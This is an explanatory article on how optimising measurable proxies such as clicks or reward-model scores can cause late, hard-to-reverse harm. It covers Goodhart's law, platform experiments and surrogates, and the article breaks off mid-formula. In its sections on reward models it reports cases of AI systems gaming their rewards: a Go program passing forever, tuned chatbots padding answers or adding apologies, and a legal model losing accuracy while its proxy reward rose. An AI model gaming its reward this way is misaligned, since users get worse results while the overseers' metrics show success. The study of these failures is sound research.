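# How optimising AI systems for measurable proxies can cause harm that appears late and is hard to undo

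## Proxies, experiments and the kind of harm in question

Companies that run social feeds, search engines and chatbots tune them to raise quantities they can measure within days, such as clicks or approval ratings, and expect the things they want to rise as well. Sometimes those things fall instead, and the fall takes months or years to show. Facebook, for example, once gave a random group of users a feed with fewer ranking penalties for clickbait and other low-quality material. After a month these users were more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more impressions (times an item was shown to a user), but after two years they were less active (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, 2024).

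A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone uses in place of a *goal* that is hard or slow to measure. The substitution is easy to miss. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes a study in which Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked for the entries in a medical record that best predict a stroke. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a risk factor. The data recorded billing codes for strokes rather than strokes themselves, and a patient gets such a code by going to a doctor and having tests. The model had largely learnt to identify people who use a lot of health care.

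An online platform's "goal" can mean two things. One is the firm's own long-run results, such as keeping users and earning lasting revenue. The other is *welfare*, meaning how well people's lives go, including by their own considered judgement, as distinct from what they click. The Facebook figures concern only the firm's results. They show that people used Facebook less after two years, but not whether this left them worse off.

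*Engagement* means users' recorded actions on an item, such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and watch time. *Retention* means whether users keep coming back, which platforms usually measure by counting daily or monthly active users. Companies measure how a change affects either one with an *A/B test*, a randomised experiment that compares users who get the change with users who do not. The difference found within a few days or weeks is the *short-run effect*. The *long-run effect* is the effect on all users after months or years. The most direct way to measure it is a *long-term holdout*, a random group that the company keeps off a change for that long. Facebook's group was a long-term holdout, kept off the quality terms that everyone else had.

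### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link with a goal once someone uses it as a target. It began as a joke about money. In the early 1970s central banks increasingly guided policy by a monetary aggregate, a count of the money in the economy, because it had moved with incomes and hence with inflation. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, had helped to estimate one such relationship for Britain. The relationship looked stable enough for the Bank to cite it in arguing for lifting direct controls on lending in 1971, but it broke down within a couple of years, as Goodhart recalled in *Whither Now?* (1997). Banks, newly free to compete, offered such high interest on large deposits that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money again. Each such loan increased the monetary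 aggregate but added almost nothing to national income.

Similar relationships broke down in most developed countries in those years, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the monetary aggregate that the central bank had chosen to watch. Goodhart generalised the pattern in a footnote to a paper for a 1975 conference in Sydney, writing that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes".

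In an encyclopedia entry, reposted online as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart describes his law as a throwaway line based on limited observation. He concedes that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have weakened some of the relationships anyway. But he was struck that the monetary aggregates chosen as targets failed worse than the others. In Britain, the narrower measure M1 kept its old relationship while the favoured broad one lost it. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to report success, so they may ignore it when they see the people they regulate manipulating the number.

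The American psychologist Donald Campbell had independently reached a similar law through work on evaluating social programmes. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives Campbell precedence, while Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say more cautiously that Campbell's law arguably has it. The law holds that the more heavily public decisions rely on a number, the harder people will try to corrupt it, and that their efforts will also damage the activity it tracks. English hospitals were an example of both effects in the 2000s, when they had targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Thomas and Uminsky report that, according to official figures, staff saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients said so in a survey, which suggests that someone was manipulating the figures. Some hospitals also damaged care itself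 by cancelling scheduled operations to free staff for the emergency room, or by keeping patients waiting in queues of ambulances.

The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the audit of British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Strathern was following an essay on accountability by Keith Hoskin, and her wording, as McIntyre (2000) observes, is shorter and more general than Goodhart's. Her example was the upper second, a degree class that becomes less informative about the individual student the more it becomes the expected result.

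These statements describe different losses. Goodhart's concerns a relationship between two quantities. When that relationship fails, the central bank loses a policy tool, and inflation may or may not get worse. Strathern's concerns information. A degree class that nearly everyone gets no longer distinguishes between students, though they may have learnt as much as ever. Only Campbell's law predicts that the underlying activity deteriorates. Popular use has blurred these differences, and Manheim and Garrabrant suggest that the term "Goodhart's law" may have become ambiguous as a result. The harm in question for tuned AI systems is the kind Campbell's law describes, but it appears after a long delay. A proxy that has only stopped being informative is not yet an example of it.

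### How a metric becomes a product

Goodhart's law applies when a measure becomes a target. Thomas and Uminsky point out that in machine learning the measure is the target from the start, because training a model means adjusting its parameters to reduce a numerical loss. Platforms have further targets above the model's. Cunningham and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with staff from seven major content-ranking platforms, distinguish four levels.

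| Level of objective | What it settles | Typical measures | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | Which items a user sees, and in what order | Predicted chance of a click, predicted quality | Every time a feed loads |
| Launch | Whether a change goes out to all users | Differences in clicks, impressions and quality in an A/B test | 1 to 2 weeks |
| Holdback | Whether a team has met its goal | Differences in impressions, daily active users and quality against a holdout | 6 to 12 months |
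| Topline | How a team or the whole company is doing | Daily active users, revenue, quality | Quarters and years |

The value function is typically a weighted sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feed scores each post by adding the predicted probability of a click to 0.1 times a quality rating between 0 and 1. A sensational post with a 10% chance of a click and a quality rating of 0.2 scores 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.12. A careful post with a 6% chance of a click and a rating of 0.9 scores 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15, so it ranks first. If the feed drops the quality term, as Facebook did for its holdout group, the sensational post ranks first, by 0.10 to 0.06. Real formulas often have hundreds of additional terms and adjustments.

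An engineer who wants to change one of those weights runs an A/B test. If clicks or impressions rise over a week or two without visible damage to quality, there is a good case for launching the change. Months later, the team compares everything it has launched with a holdout group to see whether daily active users rose too. Above the team, executives watch the totals. The complaint that a platform "maximises engagement" can therefore mean four different things, and it may be true of the ranking formula but false of the company's goals. Platforms would often like to set the weights directly for long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to do it. Experiments can test only a small share of the possible combinations of weights, and ordinary usage data mix the effect of the weights with differences between users.

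Each level serves as a proxy for the one above it. The gap between a metric's short-run and long-run value to the firm lies between the launch test and the topline. The gap between metrics and welfare lies above daily active users and revenue, and a company can close the first gap completely without narrowing the second. The quality measures used at every level narrow the second gap somewhat, to the extent that they capture what is good for users and were not chosen mainly to satisfy advertisers or regulators.

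Platforms run launch tests in very large numbers. Those with over ten million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the working knowledge of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Booking.com runs more than 25,000 a year, or about 70 a day, and Microsoft runs about 100,000 a year. Most experiments in the industry last two weeks or less, according to *Top Challenges from the first Practical Online Controlled Experiments Summit* (Gupta, Kohavi and colleagues, 2019), which draws on thirteen organisations that had together tested more than 100,000 treatments in a year. A social network may learn enough in under a week, while a travel site has to wait for people to book, and at least seven platforms have run some tests of a single feature for three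 months or more.

Participants in the 2026 workshop agreed that platforms put long-term business results first but cannot run ordinary experiments long enough to observe them, so they extrapolate. Sigerson and colleagues describe the standard problem as predicting how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect daily active users over six months, using seven days of data on signals such as clicks, comments and return visits. They add that a similar problem may exist for chatbots, where the change would be to the language model or its standing instructions. The forecast is only one input to a launch decision. Most participants thought that effects rarely change sign between the short run and the long run, though with tens of thousands of tests a year, such reversals can still happen fairly often.

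### What counts as the harm

A disappointing year after a promising test can have many causes, and most of them have nothing to do with proxies. A case counts in full only if it meets five conditions:

1. The proxy rose.
2. The goal suffered, whether that goal was the firm's long-run results or people's welfare.
3. The optimisation caused the loss.
4. The loss appeared after the company had taken its decision.
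5. The loss persisted once the optimisation stopped.

"Suffered" means worse than it would have been without the change, so the hard part is establishing causation. Users may leave because a rival has opened or because the school holidays have begun. Goodhart could only compare watched aggregates with unwatched ones to separate the effect of watching from that of an oil shock. A platform can get better evidence by assigning users at random, though long experiments can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) includes survivorship bias among the problems. If a change drives off the least committed users, an analysis of those who remain can make the change look like a success.

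The condition on timing separates a hidden loss from one that managers knowingly accept, as they do when they launch even though the test shows revenue rising and visits falling. Persistence separates damage that is hard to undo from damage that ends when an engineer restores the old settings. It is awkward to check because somebody has to stop the optimisation and then keep measuring.

Facebook's holdout meets some of these tests, but it is unclear whether it meets the others. Activity in the group rose and later fell below that of other users. Facebook had picked the group at random, so the missing quality terms probably caused the difference. The loss was to the firm. Facebook was running an experiment and had not decided to remove the terms for everyone, but the results after one month would have favoured doing so. Whether the loss persisted is unclear, because neither Cunningham and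 colleagues nor Sigerson and colleagues report whether activity recovered in users who got the quality terms back.

Accidents, bugs and reward hacking resemble this kind of harm but differ from it. An accident is sudden, so people can date it and look at what happened just before, which they can't do with a slow decline in visits. A bug is behaviour that nobody wanted and that the metric did not reward. If a feed fails to load, the dashboard shows a loss of clicks, but if the feed fills up with clickbait, the dashboard shows a gain, because the feed is doing what the metric rewards. *Reward hacking*, in which a program finds an unintended way to score well, is closer to the harm. Thomas and Uminsky mention a reimplementation of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever when passing was an allowed move. But anyone who watched that program play would have seen the problem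 at once, and the term usually refers to the algorithm's own behaviour, whereas the slow cases also involve people.

The boundary with deliberate misuse, which requires someone who intends the damage or knows of it, is less clear. The bank Wells Fargo used cross-selling, the sale of further products to existing customers, as a measure of long-term customer relationships, and pressed its employees so hard to raise it that they opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. The fraud was deliberate, but the pressure to raise the metric encouraged it. A case can also become deliberate misuse once a company knows of the harm. If a company keeps tuning for clicks after its own holdout has shown a loss at two years, it can no longer call that loss an unforeseen side effect.

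## How optimising a proxy separates it from the goal

A proxy can diverge from its goal even when nobody cheats or makes an obvious mistake, because repeatedly choosing the option with the highest score changes how well the score tracks the goal. The mathematics is the same whether the goal is a firm's long-run results or people's welfare, so "goal" here means either one unless an example concerns only one of them.

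### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the relationship between a proxy and a goal. They often occur together.

*Regressional* failure affects any inexact metric, even one that equals the goal plus some noise. High scorers tend to have both a high goal value and favourable noise. Suppose a platform tests a thousand versions of its ranking formula for a fortnight and launches the winner. The winner is probably good, but it probably also benefited from chance during the test, and it will do less well after launch.

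*Extremal* failure occurs when the proxy and the goal move together over the ordinary range but not at extreme values. This can happen because the proxy is too simple a rule fitted to ordinary cases, or because a different process takes over beyond some point. For example, developers often tune chatbots against a *reward model*, which is trained on people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they will prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes a hypothetical case in which longer answers were always better in those comparisons. The reward model may then score longer answers higher at any length, and tuning pushes the chatbot to lengths at which extra words no longer help. Gao and colleagues had seen tuned models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

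*Causal* failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learnt to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Perhaps apologies were common in the better answers in its training data. But a chatbot can add an apology to any answer without improving it.

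*Adversarial* failure requires other agents with goals of their own. Publishers who learn that a feed ranks posts by predicted clicks will write headlines that attract clicks, and a high score then indicates that the publisher wants traffic. Sometimes the incentive creates the behaviour, as when a platform pays per view and people set up accounts just to generate views. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras.

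These definitions leave out timing. Regressional error is complete at the moment of selection and shows up as soon as anyone measures again. The other three can act slowly. A company may approach an extreme through hundreds of small launches, each harmless by itself. A notification can bring people back to a product today for reasons unrelated to liking it, and they may take months to start ignoring it. Publishers need time to discover what a feed rewards. Failures that take a long time to develop can still appear suddenly. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), extremal failure tends to involve a sharp change in behaviour with little or no warning, which makes it harder to anticipate than the regressional kind.

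The short online post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a useful category and that the regressional variant does not resemble what Goodhart's original law was about. The second objection has some merit, because the simplest kind of noise makes high proxy scores overstate how well the goal is met but never makes further selection harmful.

### The best of a thousand candidates

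Suppose someone chooses among candidates, such as posts, answers or versions of a ranking formula, by taking the one with the highest proxy score U. Each candidate's score is U = V + E, where V is its goal value and E is an error. V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The standard deviation of U is √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the winner's expected proxy score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Since V and E have equal variance, each accounts on average for half of any given U, and the winner's expected goal value is about 2.3. More generally, V's expected share of U is the variance of V divided by the sum of the two variances, so the share is smaller when the proxy is noisier.

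| Candidates | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected goal value | Goal value if one could select on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

As the search grows, the gap between the selected candidate's proxy score and its goal value, V, widens from 1.1 to 3.4, but V never falls. A candidate picked at random would have an expected V of 0, so selecting on the proxy does better than random choice at every search size. The candidate falls short only of the value its proxy score predicted, and anyone who knows how noisy the proxy is can correct that prediction by halving it. A platform that launches the winner of a thousand tests should expect a smaller gain than it measured, but on these assumptions it has no reason to regret the launch.

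### When the error has a heavy tail

That result depends on how the error is distributed. Under a normal distribution, very large errors hardly ever happen. An error more than six standard deviations above the mean is over a million times rarer than one more than three above it. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, large errors remain fairly common. Under a power law, for instance, doubling the size of an error might make it only 5.7 times rarer, whatever its initial size.

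El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the effect of optimising a proxy depends on how its errors are distributed. They examine whether the proxy and the goal still correlate among the candidates with the highest proxy scores. If the correlation has dropped to about zero, further selection is useless, which they call a *weak* Goodhart's law. If it has become negative, further selection is harmful, which they call a *strong* Goodhart's law. With normally distributed errors, the correlation goes to zero, but extremely slowly. With exponentially distributed errors and a goal that ranges from 0 to 1, it reaches zero at a definite point, after which the expected goal value stays level while the proxy keeps rising.

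Power-law errors produce the strong form. Suppose again that the goal lies between 0 and 1, and that the chance of an error exceeding a given size falls as that size to the power 2.5. To clear a threshold of 2, the best candidate needs an error of at least 1 and the worst needs an error of at least 2, so the best is 5.7 times as likely to pass. The ratio falls to 1.27 at a threshold of 11 and 1.025 at 101. At very high thresholds, nearly every candidate who passes does so because of a very large error, and such errors are almost equally common among good and bad candidates. As the threshold rises, the expected goal value of those who pass therefore increases at first, then drops sharply, and finally returns to its level without selection.

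"Harmful" here means that further selection loses gains already made, not that the result becomes worse than a random choice. For the result to be worse than random, the error must depend on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst candidates have the heaviest error tails. As selection tightens, the expected goal value falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of the goal.

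Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine such dependence more closely. They reserve "strong" for cases in which optimisation drives the goal to its minimum, and they class independent heavy-tailed errors as "weak". They also add a "benign" form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes but the goal keeps improving, as in the example with 1,000 candidates. In their strong example, the error tends to be large when the goal is small and, unexpectedly, the goal collapses faster when the tail is lighter. Each doubling of the proxy threshold divides the expected goal value by about 8 for one tail and by about 16 for a lighter one. Predicting the damage therefore requires knowing which candidates tend to have large errors, as well as how heavy the error's tail is.

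A proxy that correlates highly with the goal overall can still fail under strong selection. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough limit on how selective one can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and goal, keeping less than about the top half may already be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with normal errors, the correlation is only 0.71, but selecting the top one in a million is still safe.

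El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender whose designers underestimate how far users' tastes drift towards what they have already seen. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, the designers' measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' satisfaction. The best setting for satisfaction had a satisfaction score of 56,539, while the setting that did best on the designers' measure had a satisfaction score of 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that such a simple model is not compelling evidence about real platforms. Nobody seems to have established how heavy the tails of real engagement metrics are, and Majka and El-Mhamdi call for this to be measured.

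### When the proxy leaves something out

Even a proxy that measures one part of a goal perfectly, with no noise, can cause harm if it omits another part that competes for the same resources. Suppose a feed has ten slots, with x given to posts that attract clicks and y to posts that users value on reflection, so x + y = 10. Users' welfare is ln x + ln y, so both kinds of post add to welfare, but each additional post of either kind adds less. The platform can measure only clicks, and its proxy is ln x. Welfare equals ln(xy), so feeds with a higher product xy have higher welfare.

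| Click slots, x | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, ln x | 0.69 | 1.10 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.79 | 1.95 | 2.08 | 2.20 |
| Product, xy | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 | 24 | 21 | 16 | 9 |

The proxy rises at every step, but the product rises from 16 to 25 and then falls to 9. Between x = 2 and x = 5, a company that surveyed its users carefully would have found that each change made them better off. It would have found the same if the y posts had not mattered and welfare had kept rising to the end, so these early results cannot show that the next step is safe.

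Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result about an optimiser whose proxy includes only some of the attributes people value, when limited resources force trade-offs between those attributes. If the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because the optimiser can trade whatever remains of it for more of the attributes in the proxy. The paper adds a condition, roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Under that condition, total value ends up below any given level if the omitted attributes can fall low enough. This holds for any optimisation method. In the paper's example, a content platform cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but its proxy covers only two of them. Total value rises, levels off and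 then falls, whichever two the proxy covers.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the basic model but argues that this theorem misplaces the problem. The theorem predicts disaster only if the attributes the proxy leaves out can fall far enough, and often they cannot. In Neth's example, the goal is the sum of happiness and beauty, and the proxy is happiness alone. Maximising the proxy brings the total to about 4.25, which is a loss if the world starts with 3 of each but a small gain if it starts with 2 of each. The theorem also doesn't cover goals with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail for those goals too.

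Neth proposes a simpler condition, *Actual Balance*, which holds when some neglected attribute is above its minimum today and any state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than doing nothing would have. For a feed, the condition might be that it now contains some accurate news and that a feed with none would be worse, however many clicks it got. This seems a modest assumption for most feeds. Neth also separates two losses that discussions of Goodhart's law tend to conflate, one relative to the best attainable state and the other relative to the status quo. In the world that starts with 2 of each, optimising the proxy gives a total about 2.4 below the best possible but 0.25 above the starting point. Only a loss relative to the status quo is harm in the sense of being worse off than without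 the change. Neth states that these results concern the long run and imply nothing about how soon the decline begins.

### How reward-model scores rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured the curve for language models in 2022. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". They used it to label comparisons between answers, trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies, and then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies. The goal here is therefore agreement with another model, rather than the firm's results or anyone's welfare. This makes the experiment clean, but it leaves out any gap between what raters choose and what is good for them.

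They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n* sampling the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers score higher. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model's output from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and wrote d for its square root. The gold score R then followed

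- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are invented values, best-of-n reaches its peak at d = 2, or about 150 answers per question, with a gold score of 1. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, the gold score is down to 0.75, though the proxy's own score has gone on climbing. The best-of-n formula also passed a real test of prediction. Gao and colleagues chose it on data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

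The researchers interpret α as reflecting regressional failure and β as reflecting mostly extremal failure, because optimisation moves the answers away from those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies and more comparison data gave better results. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. Optimising a larger language model against the same proxy did not make the problem worse, as its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. None of the models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, so the formulas may not hold for models that are.

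Later work has found the same pattern outside that set-up. Some newer tuning methods train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) shows that the reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem in these methods and may have made it worse. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, direct methods and selection among finished answers.

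Optimising a proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe this pattern as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among answers, including best-of-n. But *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that their analysis also covers conditions under which the true reward improves throughout, declines from the start, or declines and then recovers. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell almost at once, from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45 of a 476-step run, while its proxy reward rose. By the end, the model got 141 of 320 test examples wrong that it had got right before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had also become longer, with more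 citations and legal jargon.

Measuring the goal directly may not reveal when optimisation starts to make some outcomes worse. *CriticHack* (2026) shows that when a robot's control program was optimised against a learned visual reward, its overall success rate could rise while one specific error, handling the wrong object, also became more frequent. Similarly, average satisfaction on a platform could rise while a minority of users do worse.

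*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) links the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. It proves that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, more data helps only a little. If every comparison is relevant to every question, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 38%. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

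### Proxies that keep working

Many proxies, including exam marks, credit scores and click predictions, remain somewhat informative even though people have optimised against them for years. If reversals are as rare as most of Sigerson and colleagues' experts think, a firm that follows its launch metrics will usually make the decision that is better for the firm.

In these models, optimising a proxy can still serve the goal under certain conditions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that an error that is the same for every option does no harm, because it leaves their order unchanged. Independent normal errors reduce the benefit of optimisation but never reverse it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, the proxy becomes an excellent guide at the highest scores, since an extreme score is then much more likely to come from an extreme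 success than from an extreme mistake. An incomplete proxy is also safe if the best attainable state would neglect the missing attributes anyway. In Neth's example, the goal is x + 2y, the budget is x + y = 5 and the proxy is y, so spending everything on y maximises both the proxy and the goal.

It is hard for someone optimising a proxy to tell which case applies, because an error with a heavy tail may cause trouble only under very strong selection. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, with power laws for both the goal and the error, selection became harmful only when it was stricter than about one in four million. Such a proxy would have an excellent record for a long time. The objection therefore shows that failure is not inevitable, but a good record under moderate selection is poor evidence of what will happen under much stronger selection.

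### Limiting how hard to optimise

One remedy for over-optimisation is to optimise less. Developers commonly penalise a language model for moving away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up such a penalty worked just like stopping early. The model stopped sooner on the same curve, but the curve was no higher, though they suspected that this depended on details of the training. Stopping early works only if developers know roughly where the curve peaks. Aouad and colleagues propose letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of relevant data. Khalaf and colleagues instead treat very high proxy scores as partly suspect and choose the strength of selection accordingly. Developers can also refresh the proxy by collecting new judgements and retraining the reward model during optimisation. By Gao and colleagues' formula, this reduces the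 extremal loss but not the regressional loss.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two further restrictions. The first forbids the optimiser to change anything the proxy omits, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. The second keeps updating the proxy so that it always measures what matters most at the moment. In the feed with ten slots, one more click post adds about 1/x and one more valued post about 1/y. At x = 2 these are 0.5 and 0.125, so ln x is a good proxy. Beyond x = 5 another valued post adds more, and the platform should switch to ln y. The optimiser must also move slowly enough for people to make the switch in time. Neth replies that these restrictions require measuring the omitted attributes, and that anyone able to measure them would not have needed the proxy.

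Neth's own suggestion, "chill optimization", is less demanding. One pursues the best available proxy, watches whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stops when they get worse. Neth acknowledges that even this is demanding when the effects come late. Suppose the platform starts from x = 2, adds one click slot a month, and learns about its users' welfare three months afterwards. Welfare first falls in month four, at x = 6. The platform learns of the fall in month seven, when x is 9 and the product has dropped to 9, from 16 at the start.

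## Why short experiments miss later effects

The three-month lag in that example is imaginary, but real platform changes can also take months to have their full effect, and most tests end within two weeks. To decide sooner, platforms rely on a *surrogate*, a short-run measurement used to predict a long-run effect. A streaming service might use viewing time in the first week to predict how many people will still subscribe in six months. Nearly all research on online surrogates concerns the firm's long-run results, so "long-run outcome" here means retention or revenue rather than welfare.

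### What a surrogate has to capture

The idea comes from medicine, where deaths and recoveries can take years to observe. In trials of AIDS drugs, researchers could measure the virus in patients' blood long before they could compare death rates. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice stated the standard condition for a valid surrogate: given the short-run measurements, the long-run outcome is independent of the treatment. Statisticians write this as Y ⟂ A | S, where Y is the long-run outcome, A is the treatment and S is the set of short-run measurements. Take two subscribers with the same first-week viewing time, one who had the new version of the service and one who had the old. If the condition holds, knowing which version each had does not improve a forecast of whether they will stay.

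Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024), in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, point out that this condition has two parts. Nothing unobserved may influence both the short-run measurements and the long-run outcome, and the whole effect of the treatment must pass through the short-run measurements.

Free time is a common reason why the first requirement fails. People with more of it watch more and also cancel less. Suppose that in past records, retention is 2 points higher for each extra hour of weekly viewing, but 1.5 of those points come from free time. A new feature that adds an hour of weekly viewing gives nobody more free time, so it raises retention by only 0.5 points, not the 2 points forecast from the records. Assigning users to the feature at random does not correct the forecast. It makes the two test groups alike, but the assumed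 link between viewing and retention still comes from records of people who chose how much to watch.

The second requirement fails when an effect bypasses the surrogate. If a music service plays more advertisements, people may listen as much as before for a fortnight while becoming steadily more annoyed, and then leave. This failure is almost inevitable when a change is permanent, because the extra advertisements will still be playing in month seven, and measurements from week two cannot capture their effect then. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem, since the classical theory assumes that all of a treatment's effects pass through the short-run outcomes. Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Many Hands Make Light Work*, looked for such failures in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash and found evidence that, in practice, Prentice's condition fails and the link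 between early and late outcomes is not stable.

### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate can even get the direction of the effect wrong. In the *surrogate paradox*, a change improves a measurement that normally goes with good outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, describe how this could happen on a streaming platform whose users differ in how likely they are to leave. With invented numbers:

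| Users | Share of all users | Change in daily use | Change in retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never likely to leave | 90% | +5 minutes | none |
| Likely to leave | 10% | −10 minutes | −4 points |
| Everyone | 100% | +3.5 minutes | −0.4 points |

Average use rises by 3.5 minutes a day because 90% of users spend 5 more minutes on the service and 10% spend 10 fewer. Retention falls because the departure rate rises by 4 percentage points among a tenth of users, which means 4,000 more departures on a service with a million subscribers. If past records link each extra minute of daily use to a 0.1-point increase in retention, the platform will forecast a retention gain of 0.35 points and launch the change.

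Within each group, use correctly indicates retention, since people leave only in the group that watches less. The average across both groups misleads because it weights every minute equally, although only the minutes of people who might leave are relevant to retention. A platform could avoid the mistake by analysing the groups separately, if it knew before the test who was likely to leave.

### Why effects change after the test

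Surrogates are more of a problem because the effects of a change take time to reach their final size. Sigerson and colleagues think this delay has various causes, which differ between platforms.

The most familiar reason is *novelty*. People try a new button because it is new, and the effect shrinks as they get used to it. When Pinterest introduced notification badges, daily active users rose by 7% soon after the experiment began, but the long-run gain was only 2.5%. Most experts at the 2026 workshop agreed that novelty effects are common but disagreed about how often they change a decision. One platform discards the first few days of data to avoid novelty effects. People used to the old design can also struggle with the new one at first, which makes early results look worse than the long-run effect.

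*Learning* works more slowly, as users find out from experience whether a site's advertisements, search results or notifications deserve their attention and adjust their habits. In Google's long experiments with the number of advertisements shown on mobile phones, the effects of this learning were still growing after many weeks. At the music service Pandora, some effects of extra advertising were more than twice as large after a year as after two months.

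Retention is especially slow to respond. According to the workshop's participants, a change in social media ranking may take around a month to produce half of its long-run effect on daily active users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a test would find about 15% of it on day 7 and 28% on day 14, compared with 98% after six months. If a change will eventually reduce daily active users by 1%, but novelty is still adding 0.5% on day 14, the loss by then is only 0.28% and the test shows a gain of 0.22%.

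*Demand pulled forward* produces early gains that later losses cancel out. Suppose a shop normally sells 100 items a month, and a discount persuades some customers to buy 20 items now that they would have bought next month. Sales are 120 in the first month and 80 in the second. A one-month test shows a rise of 20%, but over two months the shop sells what it would have sold anyway, at a lower price. Running out of good material has a similar effect. If a film service has thirty films that a subscriber would love and starts recommending two a day, it will run out on day 15, just after a two-week test has ended.

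*Samples* also differ from the population that the platform cares about, because a test can include only people who visit while it is running. A seven-day test is certain to include someone who visits every day, but it has only a 21% chance of including someone who visits at random, on average one day in thirty, and it cannot include someone who has already left. People who left a feed because of last year's changes therefore don't affect this year's tests, which measure the reactions of people who stayed. In the surrogate paradox example, the people likely to leave may well visit less often than others. The test would then include too few of them, and the change would look even better.

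### Losses too small to detect

A harmful change can also escape detection simply because its effect is small. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, writes that the vast majority of changes to digital products, such as those to recommendation algorithms, affect retention so little that only very large experiments can detect it. Chou gives the standard formula for the number of users that each of the two groups needs:

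n = 2ω(z + 0.84)² / τ²

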